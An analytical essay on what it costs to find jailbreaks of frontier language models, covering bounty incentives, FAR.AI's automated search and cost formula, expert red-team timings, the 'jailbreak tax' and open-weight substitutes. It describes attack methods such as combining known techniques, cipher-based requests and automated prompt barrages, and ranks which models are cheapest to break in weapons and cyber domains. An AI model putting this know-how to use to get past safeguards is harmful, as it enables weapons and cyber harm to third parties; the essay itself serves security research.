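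The chance of being paid is lower than the chance of finding a jailbreak, because someone else may report one first or the company may decide that the jailbreak isn't universal. Suppose our tester has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 12.5 hours. If there is a 50% chance that neither problem occurs, the chance of being paid is the 5% in the example. A company that paid every finder and accepted every working jailbreak would double the time worth spending, without raising the advertised reward.

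If five such testers enter, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the reward will probably go unclaimed. Yet an equally skilled person who kept going would find a universal jailbreak in about 120 hours on average, or three weeks of full-time work, which a criminal group could easily spend. The unclaimed reward would show only that the search was not worth the testers' time, not that the safeguard would hold.

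Better safeguards can make the problem worse. If the company halves the testers' chance of finding a jailbreak, each tester can justify only about six hours of work instead of 12.5. The model is then harder to break, but fewer people try and they give up sooner. Something like this may already be happening. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for the main AI developers, runs public contests to break them. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). When the contests began in 2024, clever testers could usually jailbreak even the best-guarded models within about a day, and the most successful tester was a lawyer from Melbourne. Testing today's agents takes much more technical skill.

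Companies also limit the number of participants by vetting applicants. OpenAI's application for its GPT-5 bounty asked for an affiliation, a track record and a 150-word plan. Anthropic wanted experienced red-teamers or people who had already shown they could find jailbreaks. Those admitted face less competition to find a jailbreak first and win the prize, so vetting may encourage each of them to work longer. But it can also keep out gifted amateurs, whose potential findings are unknown.

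Secrecy agreements are a drawback that the formula leaves out. OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 secrecy terms cover every prompt, answer, finding and message. A tester who finds three narrow jailbreaks but no universal one may therefore earn nothing and have nothing to show a future employer. For someone who mainly wants a reputation, that can outweigh a small chance of $25,000.

Participants clearly have motives besides money. In Anthropic's public demonstration, they spent an average of eleven hours each and won an average of $162, enough to justify about an hour and a half at $100 an hour. Some may have overestimated their chances of winning, and many probably took part for the puzzle. Gray Swan now offers training certificates and a route into paid testing, which should attract people who wouldn't take part for the prize money alone.

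An unclaimed reward is more informative when the company also reports how many hours testers worked. If nobody succeeds in *T* hours, and every hour has the same chance of success, we can be 95% confident that the average search takes more than about *T*/3 hours. With a shorter average, the chance of seeing no success would be below *e*⁻³, or about 5%. By this rule, the prototype classifiers would have taken these testers more than 1,000 hours to break, or $100,000 of labour at $100 an hour. Schechter's method, which uses only the unclaimed reward, would put the lower limit at $15,000. For Fable 5, the rule gives a lower limit of 333 hours, or about $33,000. This limit is lower because the testers spent less time on the model, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 was easier to break.

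The assumption that all hours are equally productive is doubtful, though. All four successes in the public demonstration came in its last two days. If success had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. The prize announcement may have drawn more effort late in the week. Participants also had to work through eight levels, presumably learning from their failures. A single attacker who spends 300 hours may therefore succeed where thirty people spending ten hours each do not. Participants in the two-month bounty averaged only about 16 hours each.

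A claimed reward can make a system look cheaper to break than it is. Under Schechter's reasoning, the $20,000 that Anthropic paid for a universal jailbreak would be an upper limit on the cost of breaking the system. But that sum was enough only because hundreds of people competed for it and nearly all of them were paid nothing, and a criminal could not expect to attract as many people on those terms.

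### Why some software flaws earn more

OpenAI pays its largest rewards for software flaws rather than jailbreaks. In November 2026 it raised the maximum to $172,000, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That is more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak. But only an exceptional critical flaw can earn the $100,000 base payment, and the other $72,000 comes from bonuses for things like a well-documented report and past contributions. The base payment for other critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT is at most $30,000, which is less than the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

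Gray Swan's contest in October 2026 advertised a larger sum, $300,000, but this was the total for all prizes. The contest also covered a different attack, indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or forum post, hoping that an AI agent will read and obey them. The victim is usually the agent's own user. According to Kahn, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes. Google and Meta have thus helped to fund prizes for attacks on their customers' agents, while excluding jailbreaks from their own bounty programmes.

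Brokers who buy software exploits and resell them, largely to governments, pay far more than any jailbreak bounty programme. They have advertised millions of dollars for the most powerful attacks on phones.

One possible reason is that software flaws are easier to repair. A reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a bug and test the fix, and OpenAI pays a bonus for a good one. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes OpenAI's reason for excluding forbidden content from its public safety bounty, which is that such problems are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Anthropic also considers software flaws easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

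In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fixing a software bug rarely inconveniences customers for long, but this classifier continued to do so, and it may not stop a reworded version of the attack. A report that leads to such a fix is worth less to the company than one that lets it remove a flaw permanently.

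The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks should hold down the reward for all of them, so it can't explain why OpenAI pays $50,000 for one kind. The likely reason is the severity of the possible harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved their largest rewards for jailbreaks involving biological or similar weapons, where a single success could kill many people.

Severity alone does not explain the price, though, because we would then expect a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon to be worth more than any flaw in ChatGPT's software. The price also depends on who suffers the harm. A serious software flaw could expose customers' private conversations, and OpenAI would lose business and face lawsuits. The victims of a biological attack would mostly be strangers to the company, which would bear only part of the harm. Google's priorities fit this explanation, since its highest AI rewards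 go to attacks that make its products take harmful actions or leak a user's sensitive data. OpenAI could reply that one jailbreak report is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, because an attacker would still have to evade account bans and do a great deal of laboratory work.

Resale demand best explains the brokers' prices. A government can use a secret phone exploit for months before anyone notices, and the phone's maker has to outbid it or rely on the finder's scruples. A jailbreak runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can read the conversation and change the safeguards for everyone overnight. Buyers can also use other models, which limits what they will pay. But OpenAI can also repair a flaw in ChatGPT's servers overnight, and it still offers $172,000 for the worst such flaws. Resale demand therefore probably accounts for little of the difference between OpenAI's own rewards.

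### Finders who publish, sell elsewhere or keep quiet

Some people give their jailbreaks away. Pliny the Liberator posted a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 within days of the model's release in June 2026. Anthropic examined the examples and told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers in them. Those answers may have come from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5's classifiers block a request. The company said the rest contained only general information that was already public, and that a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous material.

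A bounty programme would have tested the claim against fixed questions, but Pliny got attention on social media without such a test. Publishing can make sense even for someone whose jailbreak would qualify for a bounty. In the earlier example, a tester who already had a universal jailbreak would have a 50% chance of being first and having it accepted, so the $25,000 reward would be worth an expected $12,500. Anyone who expected to gain more than that from publicity, in consulting work or satisfaction, would do better to post it. At the same odds, OpenAI's $50,000 reward raises the threshold to $25,000. Clever people with little interest in money may not be tempted by either reward.

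Other finders sell to third parties. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks and other flaws in AI products, keeps a catalogue of them and runs it against each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that eleven of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day, before Anthropic cut the test short by suspending access. The same catalogue had produced 91 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN sells a scanning tool based on this work, so it benefits when customers worry about jailbreaks. Hall does not say how much each jailbreak unlocked, and they may all have been narrow. Still, the results show that a developer's own bounty can report almost no successes while another buyer already has a list of jailbreaks that work.

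Finders with the most valuable jailbreaks may tell nobody, as Ozment warned about software flaws. A fraudster who uses a jailbreak every day would lose income by reporting it. A higher reward might persuade some of these finders to report, if they trusted the company enough to identify themselves. Vetting makes even that unlikely, since few criminals have a track record they could cite in an application.

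Critics argue that the programmes underpay legitimate testers too. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded only six flaws, and that the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the programme's minimum. OpenAI also requires a problem to recur in at least half of all attempts, although a terrorist might need only one success. The paper's most likely explanation for the small payouts is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. But too few people may have heard of the programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the company doesn't publish its decisions. The programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks, so the $250 average is not a price for them.

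The author proposes much larger rewards for the worst jailbreaks, such as one that takes someone with no expertise through the whole process of making a weapon. The author also suggests that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, and let unknown testers prove themselves in a practice environment with nothing sensitive in it.

The companies restrict their programmes for practical reasons. Anthropic kept its May 2025 programme small so that it could respond quickly to testers working against a deadline. Open programmes attract many worthless submissions. Anthropic's software bounty rules allow it to dismiss false or merely theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI, and require a working demonstration with every submission. Companies also have reason to keep reports secret, because a report of a successful biology jailbreak contains both a usable attack and the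 dangerous answers it produced.

Paying only the first finder is harder to defend for jailbreaks than for software bugs. Anthropic's software bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. That is reasonable when the second report describes a bug that engineers are already fixing. But two universal jailbreaks may exploit different weaknesses, and the company needs to know about both. Under OpenAI's earlier terms, the second finder could have received only a smaller, discretionary award. OpenAI did not repeat the first-finder condition when it announced the $50,000 reward.

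## What it costs to find a jailbreak under test conditions

Testers can measure how hard a jailbreak is to find without waiting for someone to claim a bounty, either by adding up what automated attacks cost or by timing an expert. In July 2026 FAR.AI reported running the same automated attacks against four leading commercial models and breaking two of them for a few hundred dollars or less. Experts at Britain's AI Security Institute have broken every system they have tested, taking from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

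### FAR.AI's automated search

Timm and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They prepared 360 prohibited requests, 72 in each of five domains, from chemical threats to cyberattacks. Half were for technical details with little innocent use, and outside specialists reviewed these requests. The rest were less technical but openly stated a harmful aim.

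Nearly all of the requests needed a jailbreak. When the testers sent each one to each model ten times without disguising it, Claude answered none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each. Grok answered 15, all of them technical, which was about 8% of the technical half. For those, someone using Grok would have needed only to repeat the request.

The testers built their attacks from 67 known techniques. Each candidate attack combined one technique that carried the harmful request with others that supported or disguised it. More than 100 million combinations were possible. The testers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand, favouring techniques that tend to work.

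Trying all 1,500 candidates on every request would have cost too much, so the testers narrowed them down in three stages. They tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones there. Candidates that again succeeded on at least half went on to all 72 requests in the domain, and the testers called a candidate universal for that model if it reached a 75% success rate. An AI grader counted an answer as a success if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

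Of the random candidates, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 (1.8%) were for Gemini. The testers spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok and $5,000 against Gemini, or $58 and $278 per jailbreak found. Of the red-teamer's 500 candidates, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 (46%) were for Gemini. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

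The red-teamer did best in the domains where random search had also done best. Timm and colleagues concluded that expertise mostly improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found. Much of the skill lay in leaving out techniques, because many of the random candidates included some that made no difference or even lowered the success rate. Many of the red-teamer's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains, whereas most of those from random search worked in only one.

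### From failed attempts to a price

The $58 and $278 are averages over many jailbreaks, but an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also imagine an attacker who has their toolkit, takes candidates from the pool in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. For one model and one domain, the expected cost is

cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N*/*W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt, which depends on how much text the attacker and the model exchange and what the company charges for it. The result can therefore change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a company halved its prices, jailbreaking its model would cost half as much, even with the same safeguards.

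The square bracket gives the average number of attempts per candidate. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. A share *s* of the candidates pass this screening and get 95 more attempts each, bringing the total for each to 103. Timm and colleagues chose 103 so that a test could distinguish a candidate that succeeds 85% of the time from one that succeeds 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger.

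The attacker tries *N*/*W* candidates on average, where *N* is the size of the pool and *W* is the number of candidates in it expected to pass both tests. If a pool of 1,000 contains ten such candidates, the attacker tries about 100. To calculate *W*, the testers add up each candidate's estimated chance of passing. They ignore candidates that succeed no more than half the time and treat those that succeed more than 90% of the time as fully reliable.

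*R* corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 when the successful candidates share no techniques and rises as they share more. Suppose only two candidates in a pool work, and they work equally well. Each combines three techniques, two of which appear in both. Together they use four different techniques and share two, an overlap of one half. The pair then counts as 1.33 distinct jailbreaks instead of two, so *R* is 1.5.

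In a hypothetical case, each attempt costs $0.02, 10% of candidates pass the screening, one in 100 candidates is universal, and *R*, the correction for near-duplicates, is 2. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, which costs $0.35. Testing 100 candidates costs $35, and *R* doubles this to $70.

That doubling is hard to justify for the attacker Timm and colleagues describe. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, someone drawing at random will need about the same number of draws to find one whether the ten are almost identical or completely different. Near-duplicates matter more after a jailbreak is found, because a company may be able to block them all with one fix. $35 therefore seems the better estimate of the cost of finding a first jailbreak.

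The formula gives these estimates for the real models:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | above $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | above $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

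In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI put the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24 instead of $206, because it simply divided its spending in that domain by the number of jailbreaks it found. The formula behind the $206 figure leaves out the middle stage of testing, which cheaply weeds out weak candidates, and corrects for near-duplicates. FAR.AI also wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain. That is an overstatement, since neither random search nor the red-teamer found a universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

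Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. A likely reason is that all four companies screen for biology before the model starts to answer. Their filters blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests. Outside biology, Gemini's filter blocked almost nothing, while Claude's blocked every request in all five domains. But a filter that catches plain requests may miss disguised ones. Grok's filter blocked 39% of the plain chemistry requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok.

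When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time, Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini the next cheapest, but the dollar amounts changed a great deal, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices. Skipping the eight-request screening raised the median cost across the domains from $164 to $925 for Grok, and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. Surprisingly, the estimates fell when the testers required a higher success rate from a universal jailbreak, partly because very high rates take fewer attempts to confirm.

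### What "above $14,200" means

The entries for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are only statistical lower limits on the cost. With no universal jailbreak in the pool, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues replace the zero with three. This is the same rule as for fruitless hours in a bounty programme. After 1,000 randomly chosen combinations fail, they can be 95% confident that an attacker would have to try more than 333 on average. They put the cost of that search at $14,200.

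Because the limit applies to the average search, a lucky attacker could pay far less. The limit also doesn't show which model is stronger, because Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for Claude, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for biology on Grok and Gemini. They give the same figure for an attacker who skips the screening, although that attacker should have to spend more. It looks like one general limit, not a separate calculation for each model. FAR.AI's statement that costs vary more than a hundredfold depends on this limit, which is about 245 times Grok's $58 but 51 times Gemini's $278.

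The cap covers only random combinations of these 67 techniques, and someone with a new technique may find a jailbreak for less. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, from the security vendor Penligent, cites OpenAI's system card for the model and reports that the AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced those attacks and took measures against them, so they may not have worked on the model FAR.AI tested in July. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by one of the FAR.AI researchers, mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be one of the jailbreaks the Institute found.

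### What the estimate leaves out

A criminal would have expenses that FAR.AI did not count. The testers counted only what they paid for requests to the models, and assumed the attacker already had their toolkit. They think the figures fairly compare the models for other attackers too, but don't show what those attackers would spend in total. If a programmer earning $50 an hour took two weeks to build a similar toolkit, the $4,000 in wages would exceed everything the testers spent on random search against Grok. The attacker could reuse the toolkit on other models, though, which would lower the expense per model.

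Account bans could cost an attacker more than the requests themselves. In the invented case, $70 pays for 3,500 requests for prohibited help. If the company closed the account after every 50 requests and a new account cost $10, the attacker would need 70 accounts, at a total of $700. The jailbreak would then cost $770 instead of $70, even though the model and its classifiers were no harder to bypass.

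Other choices may inflate the estimated cost of the search. The attacker in the formula pays for up to 103 attempts to prove that a jailbreak is reliable, but a real attacker could start using it without that proof. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

Their grader was also strict. When they checked it against human judgments of 600 answers, it had wrongly accepted only 2.3% of the failures but wrongly rejected 23.6% of the successes. If it rejected the same share of successes for every candidate jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, too low to qualify as universal.

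In biology the grader missed a third of the successes. At that rate, a candidate that worked on every request would score about 67% and fail to qualify as universal. The misses must be somewhat uneven, because ten of the red-teamer's candidates did qualify in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the grader's misses, along with the safeguards, may help explain why no universal biology jailbreaks were found for the newer models.

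The grader checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so an attacker could spend $102 on a universal chemistry jailbreak for Grok and get instructions that don't work.

### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute measures labour instead of spending, by having its experts pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. The institute sets no percentage threshold for calling a jailbreak universal, but it reports that the answers obtained with these jailbreaks are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

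The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the older one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness to get answers about biological misuse. On the newer one, getting such answers required a novel jailbreak that took more than seven hours to develop, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes the increase to better safety training, additional real-time monitoring and companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It expects a novice would take far longer than its experts did.

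Biology is one of the most heavily defended domains, and safeguards against other harms can be much easier to bypass. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. Times also varied among recent models from different companies. Davies and colleagues took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some and about five hours for others.

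A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. According to the institute, robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyber misuse. The institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious request in OpenAI's set, including multi-step tasks for AI agents. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. When FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 around the end of June, it found no universal jailbreak. Either OpenAI's updates had helped, or the institute's experts can find jailbreaks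 that FAR.AI's toolkit can't. The drop from seven hours to six does not show that safeguards got weaker, because the earlier test concerned biology rather than cyber misuse.

To compare these times with FAR.AI's figures, we need an hourly wage. The table assumes either $50, for a freelance programmer who happens to have the skill, or $250, for a specialist consultant.

| Test by the institute | Expert time | Labour at $50 an hour | Labour at $250 an hour |
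|---|---|---|---|
| Older leading system, biology | 10 minutes | $8 | $42 |
| Leading system released six months later, biology | over 7 hours | over $350 | over $1,750 |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | about 6 hours | about $300 | about $1,500 |

Even at the higher wage, the longest search costs about an eighth of FAR.AI's $14,200 cap. About 25 fraudsters who each gained $70 from the jailbreak could together pay for that search. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a biology jailbreak would pay for 200 hours of the consultant's time.

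These sums assume that an attacker can hire such an expert. Participants in Anthropic's first large bounty test spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, so an ordinary tester may find nothing in seven hours. The expert's speed also depends on years of practice and on methods developed against earlier models. If reaching that level takes 2,000 hours at $50 an hour, the training costs $100,000. Spreading that over 20 jailbreaks adds $5,000 to each, far more than the $350 for the search.

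A criminal would also have to find one of these people and offer enough to outweigh the legal risk and the loss of respectable work. For a group that already includes an expert, a jailbreak may cost no more than a day's labour, but most other groups couldn't get one this way even with $1,750 to spend.

The institute's figures in hours leave out the cost of computing, just as FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out labour. For The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reporter watched the institute's red team at work. When a model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe. A criminal would have to pay for those prompts and might lose accounts while sending them.

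### Results for newer models

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is in the model's own refusals, before any classifier is applied. However, OpenAI chose the attacks, and a new technique might succeed more often.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance of getting help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average to break Astra once and about 18 to break Gemini. Each success may yield only one answer, so we can't convert these figures into the cost of a universal jailbreak. They matter most for an attacker who needs only a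 few answers.

### Whether automation replaces the expert

FAR.AI's totals suggest that automation has already made most expert labour unnecessary for attacking weakly defended models. Random search found jailbreaks for Grok at $58 each, so even an expert whose first candidate always worked could save an attacker less than $58. At $50 an hour, that expert would cost more than they saved after about 70 minutes. For Gemini, the most an expert could save is $278, which pays for about five and a half hours at $50 an hour or just over one hour at $250.

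AI systems also did much of the work of preparing and grading FAR.AI's test. A jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, drafted most of the requests and extracted the material for the checklists, and a small OpenAI model graded the answers. People still had to collect the techniques, adapt them and check the requests. An attacker with a particular crime in mind could skip some of this work, because they would already know what to ask and could read the answers without a grader.

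Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood both the random candidates and the red-teamer's. The testers probably needed a new technique, because selecting better from the existing ones didn't help. The institute's seven-hour search also succeeded only after an expert had devised something new. Some of that inventive work can be automated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

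If AI agents learn to invent attacks reliably, the scarcity of experts will protect models much less. One skilled group could build such an agent and others could copy it, as they copy finished jailbreaks. The only costs of each new search would then be what the attacker pays for requests and for the accounts that the company closes. Automated searches tend to send many more requests than a careful expert would, so account bans could become a larger part of the cost.

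Companies can also automate the search, and they don't risk being banned from their own models. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used intensive automated testing to find universal jailbreaks and improved its safeguards against them. Timm and colleagues argue that weaknesses a cheap search can find are also easy to patch, but the company still has to patch them. All the biology attacks that had worked for the red-teamer on Grok 4.3 failed on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains the red-teamer found about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. OpenAI's automated testing evidently missed some attacks, since the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before GPT-5.6 was launched.

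## What a jailbreak is worth, given the alternatives

For an attacker who can find a jailbreak for $58, or with seven hours of an expert's time, its value depends on how good the jailbroken model's answers are and whether another tool could do the same job. In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak and whether it gave attackers anything new took two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks.

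### How much a jailbreak worsens the answers

Jailbreaks often give a model extra work, such as decoding a cipher or staying in a role, which can make its answers worse. Kristina Nikolić and colleagues measured this loss, called the jailbreak tax, in 2025 by trying eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two models from 2024. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, according to the summary in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The largest losses came from attacks in which a second AI system rephrases the request.

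Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, repeated the exercise with stronger models and better attacks. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and professional red-teamers, and 19 of them hid the request in a cipher. They used harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly on biology, instead of asking for dangerous information. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score for each jailbreak and benchmark, since a real attacker would also look for the best way to ask.

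Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, allowed to think as long as it could, lost only 7.7%. Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku couldn't.

The loss also depended on the task. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark requires by comparing models' scores with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning added one percentage point on a test of biological knowledge and 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks lowered scores by 12.0% on the first and 21.8% on the second. The researchers acknowledge that five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways, are weak evidence for a pattern. But in a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 acted as an agent, several of the jailbreaks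 reduced its performance by 40% on average. An attacker may therefore lose little performance when asking for a fact but a great deal when asking the model to carry out a long task.

Multiple-choice scores understate the damage. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so a model that falls from 62% to 42% has lost about a third of its score but more than half of its advantage over guessing. An attacker who doesn't know which of the ten ways of asking works best would also lose more.

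The averages are a poor guide to the attacks that matter most, though, because most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 25 harmful biology requests. Some complex ciphers got between 52% and 92% of the requests through but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack mentioned earlier, got 92% to 100% through and reduced Opus 4.6's ability by only 2%. It leaves the question unaltered, which may be why the model can still answer it well. Making the attack better at evading the classifier did not make the answers worse.

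Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right for an attacker who can run the strongest method. A hobbyist's cipher may fail, and even if it works, it may make the model's answers much worse.

### What the loss does to a jailbreak's value

Even a small loss can wipe out most of a jailbreak's value, because the attacker gains only the difference between the jailbroken model and the next best tool. The fraudster in the earlier example valued the guarded model's help at $500 and could gain $430 from the alternative, so a jailbreak was worth at most $70. Suppose that the value of the help falls in proportion to the benchmark score:

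| Loss of quality | Value of the help | Most the jailbreak is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | $70 |
| 2%, as with Boundary Point Jailbreaking on Opus 4.6 | $490 | $60 |
| 7.7%, the average for Opus 4.6 | about $462 | about $32 |
| 33.1%, the average for Haiku 4.5 | about $335 | nothing |

A loss of 14% is enough to make the alternative the better choice. By this measure, a worthless jailbreak becomes one that some people would pay for when the loss falls from 33.1% to 7.7%, even though the safeguards and the alternative stay the same.

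The attacker's loss is probably more than proportional when a task has many steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will complete the whole task 60% of the time, if nobody catches its errors. Cutting the chance of success at each step by 7.7%, to 87.7%, lowers the completion rate to 27%.

Comparing jailbroken models with weaker ones that nobody has jailbroken gives another measure of the loss. The jailbroken Opus 4.6, with long thinking time, beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks and came within a few points of an ordinary Opus 4.5 on four of them. The average jailbreak thus set the attacker back by roughly one release. Someone who could already use an unguarded model as good as the previous release would gain little from the jailbreak.

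### What the attacker could use instead

Anthropic provides one substitute for a jailbroken Fable 5 by passing the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block to Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8's safeguards allow the request, an attacker who jailbreaks Fable 5 gains only the difference in quality between the two models' answers.

Open-weight models are a more lasting substitute because no company can withdraw them. The best ones are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. Researchers say these models are narrowing the gap between China and the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In June 2026, Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "within months". She was arguing against restrictions on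 the two models in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

A general lag of some months may not apply to a particular crime. In cybersecurity, Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify. The two models were therefore equal on a handful of bugs, but they may not be equal on the hardest ones, where Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model. The lag could be different again in biology, because a developer can leave material about dangerous pathogens out of a model's training data. The model might then do well on general tests but be of little use for making a weapon.

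Removing an open-weight model's refusals costs very little compared with training it, and once somebody has published the result, others can download it. Running the model can cost more. Small models run on a good home computer, but the largest need a server with several specialized chips. If such a server rented for $20 an hour and our fraudster needed it for ten hours, the alternative would cost $200 instead of $20, and a jailbreak of the guarded model would be worth up to $250 instead of $70. Ten fraudsters sharing the server would each pay only $20, which helps explain why people sell access to uncensored models.

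Because open-weight models keep improving, a jailbreak loses value even if the company never repairs the flaw. If the alternative becomes worth $10 more each month, the fraudster's $70 advantage is gone after seven months. Someone who used the jailbreak once a month would gain $280 over that period ($70, then $60, and so on), compared with $490 if the alternative had not improved. The advantage returns when a company releases a better closed model, but the fraudster then has to get past that model's safeguards.

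### Whether a safeguard matters while a weaker one is available

The subtitle of FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Timm and colleagues argue that terrorists refused by one model could look for another that will help them. With jailbreaks for Grok at $58 each, this would not cost much. The differences between companies have also persisted in newer models. In November 2026, Gray Swan still found that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 6.2% chance of succeeding.

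The opposing view is that a strong model's safeguards protect the abilities that the alternatives lack. Anthropic designs its cyber safeguards on this principle, aiming to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find. If many models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix it too, although the safety margin still blocks a large share of such requests.

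Both views can be right, for different crimes. Consider three models with invented scores for ability:

| Model | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A, a leading commercial model | 100 | Strong |
| B, a rival commercial model | 90 | Weak |
| C, an uncensored open-weight model | 70 | None |

A crime that requires an ability of 60 goes ahead with C, whatever the companies do. One that requires 80 goes ahead with B, so A's safeguards don't prevent it either. Only A is good enough for a crime that requires 95, so A's safeguards prevent that crime for as long as they hold. The term "weakest model" is therefore slightly misleading, because attackers are limited by the most capable model they can afford to break.

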